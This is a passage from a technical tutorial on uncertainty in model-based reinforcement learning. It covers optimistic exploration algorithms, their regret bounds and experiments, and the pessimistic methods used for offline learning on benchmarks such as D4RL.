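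When the model is a table of counts, the possible error for a state-action pair after n visits is proportional to 1/√n. Over n visits, these errors add up in proportion to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n, so 10,000 visits contribute at most 200 times as much as a single visit. With S states and A actions, the total after t steps is of order √(SAt). Regret grows only with the square root of experience, so the average loss per episode falls tenfold when the number of episodes grows a hundredfold. This analysis assumes that exploration doesn't destroy the robot, so exploration under safety constraints needs further methods.

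### Optimism with a table of counts

UCRL2, an algorithm that Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010, applies the principle directly. It computes Weissman's L1 bound for each state-action pair, and the planner chooses both a policy and a model within these bounds. The most favourable model moves as much probability as the bound allows from the lowest-value next states to the highest-value one. On the wet square, 50 tries with an estimated success rate of 0.82 give a 95% bound of 0.38. The planner may shift half of that, 0.19, which is enough to plan as if the robot never slipped. After 5,000 tries, it may shift only 0.02.

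UCRL2 works in environments that never reset. With S states and A actions, its regret after t steps is at most of order DS√(At), up to logarithmic factors. Here D is the *diameter*, the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DSAt).

UCBVI, the method by Azar and colleagues, plans with the average model instead of searching over models, and adds its Bernstein margin to each action's value. This kind of addition is called an *exploration bonus*, and here it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Because the bonus covers only the error in the expected value of the next state, the regret over N episodes of H steps falls to order H√(SAN) once N is large enough. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode is then about √(SA/N) of the highest possible return.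 For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10% after a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

R-Max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in the early 2000s, assumes the maximum reward for every state-action pair that the agent has not yet tried often enough. Curi and colleagues report that its regret grows on the order of N^(2/3), compared with √N for UCRL2.

### Posterior sampling

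*Posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, uses a randomly drawn model instead of the most favourable one. The agent starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with data. At the start of each episode, it draws one model from the updated distribution, finds the best policy for that model and follows that policy throughout the episode.

The drawn model is not always optimistic, but the regret argument does not require it to be. Given the data, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution, so the best return in each is equal on average. The rest of the argument is unchanged. For finite state spaces, Ian Osband and colleagues proved in 2013 that the expected regret after t steps is at most of order HS√(At), up to logarithmic factors. The expectation also averages over true models drawn from the prior, so the bound gives a weaker guarantee for an environment that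 the prior makes very unlikely.

The agent has to keep the same model for the whole episode. On the lock, each drawn model specifies a complete sequence that fits everything the agent has seen, and an agent that follows these sequences needs 11 attempts on average. An agent that drew a new model before every turn would still pass the positions it knows, but in harder tasks it might set off towards one unexplored region and turn back for another before reaching either.

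Posterior sampling is difficult with the models that most agents use. Drawing an entire function from a Gaussian process over continuous states is intractable. With an ensemble of neural networks, agents usually pick one member per episode instead. This explored poorly in experiments by Curi and colleagues, who suggest that one member may be optimistic in one part of the state space and pessimistic in another, so no single member predicts a high return for the whole route to an unexplored goal.

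### Optimism in continuous state spaces

A robot with continuous positions and speeds never visits exactly the same state twice, so visit counts are of no use. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, assume instead that the next state is a linear function of known features plus normally distributed noise. Their algorithm, LC3, maintains a confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights. Before each episode, it picks the policy and the weights in the ellipsoid that together give the lowest predicted cost. If the costs lie between 0 and 1 and there are d features and p state coordinates, with d + p at least H, the expected regret is at most of order

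√( d (d + p) H³ N ),

up to logarithmic factors. For infinitely many features, the information gain takes the place of d.

The theorem assumes that the agent can solve the joint planning problem exactly, which is NP-hard in general, so Kakade and colleagues used posterior sampling in their experiments. With the best setting, the agent reached the goal of a maze in every run, taking 25 episodes on average to reach it for the first time. Neither a random walk nor PETS, which models uncertainty but doesn't direct exploration toward it, reached the goal within 50 episodes.

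The results also depended heavily on the features. With random features, the method ranked first or second among 11 algorithms on five simple control tasks but seventh on the one-legged Hopper. The method was also used to control a simulated arm and hand that had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. It succeeded within 10 attempts when the features were the predictions of six physics simulators with different settings for the ball, but made no progress with random features.

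Curi and colleagues made the joint planning problem practical with an algorithm called H-UCRL. Every model within the error bound has the form

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β u(s, a) η(s, a),

where each coordinate of η lies between −1 and 1. Choosing a model therefore means choosing η. H-UCRL treats η as a set of extra controls, as if the robot could steer its own luck within the limits of its ignorance. On the rug, the ensemble's average prediction is 0.9 metres with a disagreement of 0.14 metres. With β = 2, these "hallucinated" controls let the planner place the imagined robot anywhere between 0.62 and 1.18 metres. On well-explored floor, they have almost no effect. Any ordinary planner can optimise real and hallucinated controls together, and the robot then carries out only the real ones.

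This method adds one control per state coordinate, so a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state coordinates becomes a planning problem with 88 controls. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes an approximation that needs less computation. It draws several random values of η at each imagined step and keeps the next state with the highest immediate reward. This choice ignores later rewards, so it would give no guidance on the combination lock before the last turn.

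The regret bound for H-UCRL grows with the square root of the number of episodes but contains the factor (Lβ)^H, where L limits how quickly the uncertainty changes between neighbouring states. For Lβ = 2 and H = 50, this factor is about 10¹⁵. The factor arises because η may change abruptly from one state to the next, so the imagined path can drift far from any path a smooth model would produce.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with other methods on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from rest. The agent was rewarded only near the top, and the penalty for using the motor varied between experiments. Without a penalty, all methods solved the task. With a moderate penalty, an agent that maximised expected return succeeded only some of the time. With a larger penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded, while the others learned to leave the motor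 off. H-UCRL also learned faster on a simulated running task, even without a penalty.

### Adding uncertainty to the reward

SOMBRL, the algorithm by Sukhija and colleagues, needs neither extra controls nor a search over models. It plans with the mean model μ and pays the agent for uncertainty:

maximise over π: E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + λ u(s, a) ) ], summed over the H steps of a rollout in μ.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary *greedy* planning, which maximises predicted return. As λ grows without limit, the agent ignores the task and only explores.

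The method counts as optimistic because, with a large enough λ, the sum is at least the real return of every policy. The proof uses the model-path version of the telescoping identity. At each imagined step, it compares the true value of the state that the model predicts with the true value of the state that the real dynamics would produce. Both next states follow normal distributions with the same noise σ, and the Gaussian process bound limits the distance between their centres to (1 + √p) β u, where p is the number of state coordinates. Since values lie between 0 and H, the two averages differ by at most H times this distance divided by σ. Adding up the steps gives

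|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ λ Σ u, with λ = H (1 + √p) β / σ,

if neither the reward nor the prior standard deviation exceeds 1. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − α for all policies and all episodes at once, and the sum of u may run along either the imagined path or the real one.

To bound the regret, let U be the expected sum of u along the real path of the chosen policy. The error in its predicted reward is at most λU. The agent also receives an imagined bonus of λ times the imagined uncertainty. That uncertainty is itself a prediction of an imperfect model, so it can exceed U by up to λU. The loss in one episode is therefore at most

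λU + λ(U + λU) = (2λ + λ²) U.

The sum of U over N episodes is at most of order √(ΓN), where Γ is the information gain, because each visit to an uncertain state reduces the uncertainty there. Since λ² is of order Γ, the total regret is at most of order Γ^(3/2) √N for a fixed episode length. The bound for LC3 is smaller by a factor of √Γ, but it assumes the agent can solve an NP-hard problem exactly. Sukhija and colleagues prove the same rate, with small changes, for discounted returns and for a robot that never resets. Without resets, the agent replans only after gathering a set amount of new information.

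These theorems give little guidance on actual numbers. For 50 steps, four state coordinates, β = 4.3 and σ = 0.1, the theoretical λ is 6,450. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step would then count as about 65 units of reward, although the whole episode can yield at most 50. The regret bound is also loose. With a squared-exponential kernel, four state coordinates and one control signal, Γ^(3/2) can grow as fast as (ln N)⁹. Ignoring constants, the bound does not fall below N until N is about 10³⁴ episodes.

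### Experiments with SOMBRL

Sukhija and colleagues set λ to 10 in their Gaussian process experiments. SOMBRL learned better policies than H-UCRL and greedy planning on two classic control tasks, a pendulum and a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Training SOMBRL took 30 minutes on the pendulum and 14 on the car, while H-UCRL took 90 and 32.

For larger problems, they used ensemble disagreement as u and adjusted λ automatically, raising it whenever u was lower under the policy than under a slowly updated copy of the policy. They added the bonus to MBPO, a Dyna-style algorithm, and to Dreamer, which learns a latent model from images and trains its policy on trajectories predicted by that model. MBPO succeeded on tasks with sparse rewards only with the bonus, and the method scaled to the 67-coordinate humanoid. With Dreamer, the bonus made little difference on most tasks.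 The exceptions included the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored, and tasks with a penalty for large actions. The bonus added about 10% to Dreamer's training time.

The most demanding test used a real remote-controlled car, which had to turn and drift into a parking space and received a reward only when it was close to the target. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The same algorithm without the bonus succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay at the starting position. In simulation, the two versions performed about equally well when the car also received a reward far from the target.

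The car's λ fell in equal steps from 0.5 to 0 over the first ten episodes, after which the agent planned greedily. Optimism therefore helped the agent find the reward, and greedy planning was enough after that. The theorem does not cover this run because it requires a far larger λ that does not fall to zero. It also does not cover neural networks whose uncertainty estimates have no proved bound.

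### Exploring without a task

An agent that will learn its task only later can first explore to improve its model everywhere. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) does this with latent models. According to *E-MCTS* (Oren, Spaan and Böhmer, 2022), its only reward is the variance of an ensemble's predictions of the next latent vector. The agent trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, so it can head for places that it expects to find uncertain, whereas a bonus computed only after a visit rewards it for surprises it has already had.

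OPAX, an earlier algorithm by Sukhija and colleagues, has a guarantee for Gaussian process models. It seeks the most informative path and, like H-UCRL, chooses the most favourable model. Sukhija and colleagues later proved that choosing the most favourable model is unnecessary. If the agent maximises the sum of u in its mean model, then after N episodes no policy can accumulate more than order √(Γ³/N) of uncertainty in a real episode.

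This result applies to tasks not yet specified because it holds for any reward between 0 and 1. The error in a policy's predicted return is at most λ times the policy's accumulated uncertainty, and an agent that plans in the model falls short of the optimal return by at most twice the largest such error. However, the agent may explore regions that no later task needs. An agent with a known task can stop exploring a region once its optimistic estimate of the return there is lower than the return it already gets elsewhere.

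### Carrying uncertainty through a search tree

Programs such as MuZero plan with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of action sequences and averages the predicted returns of the simulated paths through each branch. The search already favours branches that it has rarely simulated. This preference accounts for the limited number of simulations but not for errors in the model, because further simulations add no information about the real environment.

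Oren and colleagues let the search pass model uncertainty up the tree together with the returns. If the reward at step k and the return after it are independent, their variances add up to

Var(V_k) = Var(R_k) + γ² Var(V_{k+1}).

At the end of each simulated path, a network estimates the uncertainty about everything that follows. The search then adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the value of each action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead with a standard deviation of 1 contributes a standard deviation of 0.35 at the root, so the agent can plan many steps ahead to reach a single uncertain reward.

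The test task was Deep Sea, which is much like the combination lock. The agent has to take the right action 40 times in a row, each of these actions carries a small penalty, and random play succeeds about once in a trillion episodes. With a model trained to predict the real next state, the agent reached the goal in all ten runs, for the first time after about 14,100 steps on average, or roughly 350 episodes. An agent that used the same kinds of uncertainty estimates only to choose its next action, not inside the search, needed about 24,100 steps and succeeded in 70% of runs. MuZero's standard random exploration never reached the goal.

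The method depends on the model's states distinguishing familiar situations from new ones. MuZero's training compares only predicted rewards, values and actions with their targets. Before the agent has found any reward, such a model can map every situation to the same latent vector, which makes new situations indistinguishable from familiar ones. Oren and colleagues know of no estimator that reliably detects novelty in such a model. In their MuZero-style experiment, they gave the agent the true visit counts, which a real agent with camera images would not have.

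### Planning by expected free energy

Nuijten and de Vries take their exploration bonus from *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent prefers certain observations and acts to bring them about. Their planner minimises the *expected free energy* of a plan. In their model, this equals the negative predicted reward minus the information that the plan should provide about the model's weights, up to a constant. For the transition model, the expected information from one step is

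(k/2) ln( 1 + φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ),

where k is the number of latent coordinates and φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ is the epistemic variance of the Bayesian last layer relative to the noise. A second term of the same kind covers the model that predicts observations from latent states.

The formula contains no λ, but the scale of the reward has the same effect. Dividing all rewards by 10 leads to the same plans as multiplying the information terms by 10. Nuijten and de Vries used one scale for four classic control tasks with sparse rewards, and compared their agent with PETS plus a disagreement bonus whose weight they tuned separately for each task. The table gives the share of time that each agent spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs:

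| Task | Expected free energy | Without information terms | PETS with tuned bonus | Best bonus weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 10 |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 1 |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 0.1 |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 0 |

The mountain car result is weak evidence of an advantage, because a random policy spent 32% of its time at the goal. On the pendulum and the acrobot (a two-link pendulum), the advantage is clear. Without the information terms, the agent failed on three tasks for the same reason as the planner facing the lock. The goal lay beyond the planning horizon, so all plans had the same predicted reward. On the acrobot, that agent visited 0.2% of the cells in a grid over the state space, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the cart-pole, random actions pass through the goal in half of all episodes, so the agent did not need to explore.

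After one episode on the pendulum, a typical unvisited state offered 0.105 units of information and a typical visited one 0.038, while a step at the goal gave a reward of about 7. The agent therefore explored only while no goal was in reach. This balance may not hold in larger problems, because information grows with the number of coordinates and the reward does not. The formula also counts the full information for every step a plan spends in the same unfamiliar place, although the agent would learn much less from the later steps.

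### When greedy planning is enough

Many tasks need no deliberate exploration. If the reward rises steadily on the way to the goal, an agent with even a rough model can plan toward it and collect the data it needs along the way. Curi and colleagues found no difference between greedy, optimistic and posterior-sampling agents on two robot-arm tasks with such rewards. When they made the reward in one task sparse, the optimistic agent, H-UCRL, did better. For linear systems with quadratic costs, greedy planning with simple random exploration provably achieves low regret.

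An unnecessary bonus can also slow learning. Dreamer learned faster without it on two of the tasks that Sukhija and colleagues tested, probably because the automatic rule kept λ too high. Optimism is most valuable when rewards are sparse or when a greedy agent can avoid penalties on its actions by doing nothing. Designers can often remove the need for optimism by giving a denser reward, but then they need to know in advance roughly what a good solution looks like.

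### Bonuses that reward noise

Several early methods used the model's prediction error as the bonus. On the wet square, this error never goes away because the slips are random. A bonus that includes the predicted noise also persists. Suppose the robot finds a large wet patch where the networks predict a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. A bonus of that size at every step has a discounted sum of 4 at γ = 0.9, while driving to the dock earns 0.59, so the robot would stay on the patch forever.

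The regret argument explains this failure, because it holds only if the bonus shrinks with every visit. Ensemble disagreement and the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process meet this requirement, at least approximately, because they measure only epistemic uncertainty. They can still lead the agent to spend time learning facts that are irrelevant to the reward. For example, SOMBRL's bonus adds up the uncertainty in all state coordinates, whether or not they affect the reward.

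### Miscalibration and changing environments

Optimism works only if the plausible models include the true one. If all five networks in an ensemble wrongly predict that a turn jams the lock, their disagreement is zero and the turn earns no bonus, so the agent never tries it and never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Underestimating uncertainty can therefore keep the agent from ever finding the best policy, while overestimating it leads to some unnecessary tests. Posterior sampling needs calibration over whole trajectories. H-UCRL and SOMBRL need it only for one-step predictions, which is easier to achieve, but they need it at every state and action.

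The proofs also assume that the environment stays the same. The u of a Gaussian process depends on where the robot collected data, not when, so it stays small even if the wheels have since worn down. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a term to the error bound for the total change in the dynamics since the oldest data in use. With this term, an agent that keeps all its data has no useful regret guarantee. When they gradually halved the strength of a simulated pendulum's motor, SOMBRL's regret grew linearly, meaning its average loss per episode stopped shrinking.

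To adapt to changes in the environment, the agent discards old data, either by deleting everything at regular intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes. This also raises u, which restarts exploration. Keeping less data lets the agent adapt faster but leaves less for training the model. With the best interval, regret is of order (1 + P) N^(3/4), apart from factors that depend on the information gain, where P is the total change over N episodes. This is worse than √N but still sublinear if P grows slowly enough. The agent has to choose the interval in advance.

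Iten and colleagues repeated the parking task on a real car whose maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. By episode 30, SOMBRL could no longer park the car, but the version that periodically deleted its data could.

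## How does pessimistic planning use uncertainty when no new data can be collected?

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment until training ends. The *behaviour policy* is the controller that recorded the data, such as a human or an older program. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) lists health care, digital marketing and robotics as fields that use offline learning because random experiments are costly or dangerous.

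Optimism is harmful when no new data can be collected. The regret argument for it does not apply, because visits to uncertain states add no data. If an offline robot wrongly treats the rug as harmless, no failed crossing corrects its model during training, and it loses 0.48 of return on every trip while the policy is in use.

Trusting the model's average prediction is not safe. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2012 that an agent that fits a model to a fixed dataset and simply plans with it can lose an arbitrarily large amount of return, as *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) notes. Most offline methods therefore use *pessimism*, planning as if an unfavourable but plausible model were true.

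### A lower bound on the real return

The simplest form of pessimism subtracts a penalty from the reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derive the penalty from the model-path version of the telescoping identity. Let V be the policy's true value function, and let

G(s, a) = E_P̂[V(s′)] − E_P[V(s′)]

be the model's error in the expected value of the next state. The identity is then

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ Σ γ^t G(s_t, a_t) ],

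where the outer average runs over rollouts in the model. The predicted return Ĵ(π) is the discounted sum of rewards along the same rollouts, so rearranging gives

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − γ G(s_t, a_t) ) ].

This equation is exact, so an agent that knew G could correct each predicted reward and compute the real return using only the model. But G depends on the true dynamics and the true value function, which the agent doesn't know.

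Yu and colleagues therefore replace γG with something larger that the agent can compute. They start by taking the absolute value |G|. As in the simulation lemma, |G| is at most the total variation distance between P and P̂ divided by 1 − γ. The last step needs an *admissible error estimator*, a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as this distance at every state and action. The result is

J(π) ≥ E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ u(s_t, a_t) ) ], with λ = γ/(1 − γ).

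The right-hand side is the return in the model with the reward r − λu, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. The exploration bonus in SOMBRL comes from the same kind of inequality with the opposite sign, where adding enough uncertainty gives an upper bound on the real return instead of the lower bound that subtracting enough gives. If V changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, u can bound the Wasserstein distance instead, and λ becomes γL_v.

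### Which policies can the agent match?

Let J̃(π) be the penalised return of a policy, and let Û(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along its rollouts in the model. If π̂ has the highest penalised return, then for any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λÛ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λÛ(π).

The first inequality is the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ is the best policy under the penalised reward. The last holds because the model's prediction for π is off by at most λÛ(π).

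The learned policy is therefore at most 2λÛ(π) worse than any policy π, and this loss is small if π stays where the model is accurate. This is true of the behaviour policy, which generated the model's training data, and of the best policy if it mostly visits states that the data covers well. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of 100 requires an average u of about 0.0005 along the rollouts of π. Without the penalty, the guarantee required an equally small error at every state and action, whereas the penalty allows larger errors elsewhere as long as u is at least as large as the error there.

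### How the weight changes the plan

Consider the robot at γ = 0.9, and let its direct route cross the rug on the third move. Let u be 0.014 for each move on dry floor and 0.14 on the rug, about the same as the ensemble disagreement in the earlier example. The robot can also stay parked, which earns nothing and which the model predicts without error. The discounted sum of u is 0.168 for the direct route and 0.080 for the detour, which gives these penalised returns:

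| λ | Direct route | Detour | Staying parked | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0 | Direct route |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0 | Direct route |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 | Detour |
| 9 | −0.92 | −0.24 | 0 | Staying parked |

The robot switches to the detour at λ ≈ 1.3 and stops moving altogether at λ ≈ 6. It therefore crosses the rug at λ = 1 and takes the detour at λ = 3. Crossing is worse than the detour by 0.48 per trip if the rug tangles the robot's wheels, but better by 0.11 if the rug is harmless. The dataset contains no crossing of the rug, so it cannot be used to determine which weight is better.

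At γ = 0.9, the proof gives a weight of 9, and the robot stays parked. Each move on dry floor may have an error of 0.014, so the proof does not guarantee that a trip would earn anything. If u were 0.001 on dry floor, the robot would take the detour under the same weight, with a guaranteed return of at least 0.43.

### From the proof to the implementation

At γ = 0.99, the proof requires the weight λ to be 99. Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ. They tried weights of 1 and 5 with rollouts of one and five steps, and kept the combination with the best final performance on each dataset. For two datasets they used other weights, 0.5 and 2. They also replaced the admissible estimator with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee.

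The two weights are not directly comparable, because a standard deviation has different units from a total variation distance and the benchmark's rewards are not limited to [0, 1]. But no choice of weight would have made the total variation version useful. The simulated robots in these experiments move without noise, so a model that outputs a normal distribution has a total variation distance of 1 from the true dynamics everywhere, and an admissible u would also have to be 1 everywhere. In a task that never ends, the penalty would lower every policy's predicted return by the same 9,900 and leave the choice of policy unchanged. The implementation is closer to the Wasserstein version, whose weight depends on how smooth the true value function is. Yu and colleagues call this smoothness assumption "generally impossible to verify" in the offline setting.

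The penalty still helped in experiments where the policy had to go beyond the behavior in the data. In one experiment, the data recorded a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, learning to run, and the new task also rewarded it for jumping. MOPO reached an average return of 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. Without the penalty, the average was −981 and varied widely between runs. But on a standard running task, the averages with and without the penalty were almost identical, at 6,406 and 6,409.

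Yu and colleagues also tested a penalty based on the model's true error, which they could compute in the simulator. The penalty raised the return on the running task by about 9% but did not help on the jumping task. A better uncertainty estimate would therefore have helped only modestly on these two tasks.

An experiment with a four-legged robot showed how far MOPO's policy could stray from its data. In the recorded data the robot ran straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO's return was 2,531, above the best recorded episode's 2,312. At 60 degrees it was 841, less than half of the best recorded 1,954, and at 90 degrees it was negative.

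### Stopping at unknown states

MOReL, the method by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. It labels a state-action pair *known* if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the learned and true next-state distributions is at most α, and *unknown* otherwise. A pair is therefore unknown if there is too little evidence to guarantee this bound, even if the model's prediction is accurate. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a low reward −κ at every step.

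For rewards between 0 and 1, the worst possible outcome is a reward of 0 forever, so κ = 0 is pessimistic enough. Rescaled to this range, and with exact planning and a known starting distribution, the guarantee is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2γα/(1 − γ)² + E[γ^T]/(1 − γ),

where T is the step at which the best policy π* first takes an unknown action in the real environment. The first term is twice the classical simulation lemma, restricted to known pairs. The second depends on how soon the best policy leaves the data. At γ = 0.99 it is 4.9 if that happens at step 300, but 90 if it happens at step 10. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can improve on their overall guarantee by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

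The practical version cannot check a total variation distance. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how it instead measures the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions and compares that with a threshold. If all members make the same mistake about the rug, their predictions agree, so the method treats the rug as known.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty is better than a threshold because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a threshold rules out unfamiliar states however large the reward beyond them. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that halts the rollout with a value of 0 instead of a large negative reward. This is pessimistic only if the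 remaining rewards would not have been negative. In a task where every step has a negative reward, a policy could gain by heading for unknown states to end the rollout early.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Uehara and Sun need neither a penalty nor a threshold. Their agent keeps a confidence set of models that explain the data well and solves

max over policies π of min over models P̂ in the set of J(π, P̂),

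where J(π, P̂) is the return that model P̂ predicts for π. If the set contains the true model, the lowest predicted return cannot exceed the real one, so the agent again maximises a lower bound. The size of the set takes over the role of λ.

With a maximum-likelihood confidence set, the learned policy's return falls below that of any other policy π by at most the set's error bound for the return of π. That bound depends on C, the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In the earlier example with a million candidate models, 51 million transitions are enough to guarantee that the learned policy's return is at most 10 below that of any policy with C = 1.

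Many older guarantees required *full coverage*, meaning C is finite for every possible policy. Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires only *partial coverage*, meaning C is finite for the one policy the agent is to match. If the data do not cover the best policy, the agent can still match the best policy they do cover. A recording of a competent but imperfect driver is therefore useful even if it contains no reckless driving.

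In continuous spaces C can be extremely large, because a policy rarely visits exactly the recorded states. For models that are linear in known features, coverage can instead be measured by comparing how far the policy and the data extend in each direction of feature space. With the two features for bare floor and rug, recordings from one part of the bare floor cover every route that stays on bare floor, including squares the robot has never visited, but they don't cover a route over the rug. Steier recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve a policy and, if coverage is poor, not deploying a new policy until more data are available.

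The guarantee assumes that the true model is in the candidate set. It also assumes that the agent can find the worst model in the set for every policy it considers, which is impractical for neural networks.

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter and colleagues, 2022) approximates this search by training the model against the policy. It alternates between improving the policy in the current model and changing the model to lower the policy's value. The model's loss also includes the usual likelihood of the recorded transitions, which limits how far the model can change where there are data. The recordings therefore constrain its predictions on bare floor but not on the rug, where training can push it towards predicting a tangle. RAMBO needs no separate uncertainty estimate, and its theoretical motivation relies on the same partial coverage. However, gradient steps may not find the worst model, and the weight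 on the adversarial part of the loss must also be tuned.

The worst plausible model may also be too unfavourable. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, soften the worst case with a method called PhyB. For each state and action, it ranks ten models by the value they predict for the next state, keeps the lowest five, and averages them with more weight on the lower ones. Ranking more models while still keeping five makes the average more pessimistic. On one HalfCheetah dataset, ranking 12 models instead of 5 lowered the score from 113.9 to 106.4, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Lin and colleagues prove that PhyB's predicted return is, on average, a lower bound up to a small term if the true dynamics are almost certainly among the sampled models. An ensemble of neural networks is unlikely to satisfy this condition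 exactly.

### Penalising disagreement about value

MOPO penalizes all prediction errors alike, even those that do not affect the return. MOBILE, which Yihao Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead applies the penalty to the *Bellman backup*, the step that updates an action value towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where Q is the agent's current estimate. MOBILE computes the target separately with each model in the ensemble and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the results.

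If the models disagree only about the static on a television, their targets are the same and there is no penalty. On the rug, their predicted positions have a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. If value rises by 0.1 per metre, the targets have a standard deviation of 0.013 at γ = 0.9. At the top of a staircase, the same disagreement about position could include one position with a value near 1 and another with a value of 0.

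This penalty is closer to G, the quantity in the exact equation for the return, because both measure differences in the expected value of the next state. But G uses the true value function, while MOBILE uses an estimate that is still changing during training. If that estimate gives similar values to states whose true values differ, MOBILE misses model errors that affect the return. Like MOPO, it also misses any error that all the models share.

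The methods need different kinds of coverage for the policy that the agent hopes to match:

| Method | Form of pessimism | What the policy to be matched needs |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Subtracts λu from the reward | Low total u along its rollouts in the model |
| MOReL | Halts at unknown pairs | Few or late visits to unknown pairs |
| Uehara and Sun | Plans for the worst model in a confidence set | A finite ratio C between its visits and the data |
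| RAMBO | Trains the model to lower the policy's value | The same ratio C, if training finds the worst model |
| MOBILE | Subtracts disagreement from the Bellman target | Low disagreement about next-state value along its path |

### Results on D4RL

D4RL is a widely used collection of offline datasets. Its locomotion benchmark has three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. For each robot, one dataset comes from a random policy and one from a partly trained, "medium" policy. "Medium-replay" contains the data collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

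Ni and colleagues compiled results for many methods in 2026. Averaged over the three robots, the scores include:

| Method | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 |
| MOPO | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

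VIPO, a 2025 method that also trains its model to agree with value estimates learned from the data, has the highest average in the compilation. CQL, a pessimistic method that doesn't use a model, averages 61.6. The low scores on random data fit the theory, because those data cover few good policies.

These scores overstate what a purely offline agent could achieve. Ni and colleagues say that they chose some settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, a common practice that the methods they compare also follow. In the rug example, this amounts to trying several values of λ on the real robot and keeping the best, which means collecting new data.

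Scores also depend heavily on settings and dataset versions. In the original paper, MOPO averaged 36.7 on an earlier version of the same 12 datasets, about half its average in the 2026 compilation. That gap is larger than any difference between the methods in the table. PhyB used the same main settings on every dataset and averaged 81.7 over these 12. MOReL is not in the compilation, but the results Lin and colleagues list for it average 64.3.

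Lin and colleagues also include datasets that contain only expert behaviour. By the argument above, a pessimistic agent should score about as well as the policy that recorded its data, which is about 100 here. MOReL scored 8 on HalfCheetah, 80 on Hopper and 63 on Walker2d, and RAMBO scored 79, 50 and 2 on the same tasks. Some condition of the theorems must have failed in these runs. For example, the model may have been inaccurate along the expert's path, or the uncertainty estimate may have missed errors near it. Expert data cover few states, so a policy that departs slightly from them quickly reaches states absent from the model's training data.

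Another test involved randomness, which the locomotion tasks lack. The agent had to sell a currency holding before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuated. MOPO scored 64.7, compared with 99.6 for RAMBO and 101.6 for PhyB. MOPO may have scored lower because its penalty includes predicted noise, which more data would not reduce, but the comparison does not isolate this cause.

### From pessimism to optimism

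If a pessimistic policy avoids uncertain states during training, it generates few imagined rollouts there, so the agent may never discover that the model predicts high rewards just beyond the data. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains two policies to avoid this. The first explores the model with the reward r + λu, where u is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets its weight. The method then relabels the first policy's rollouts with the penalised reward r − λu and uses them to train the second policy, which the agent will follow.

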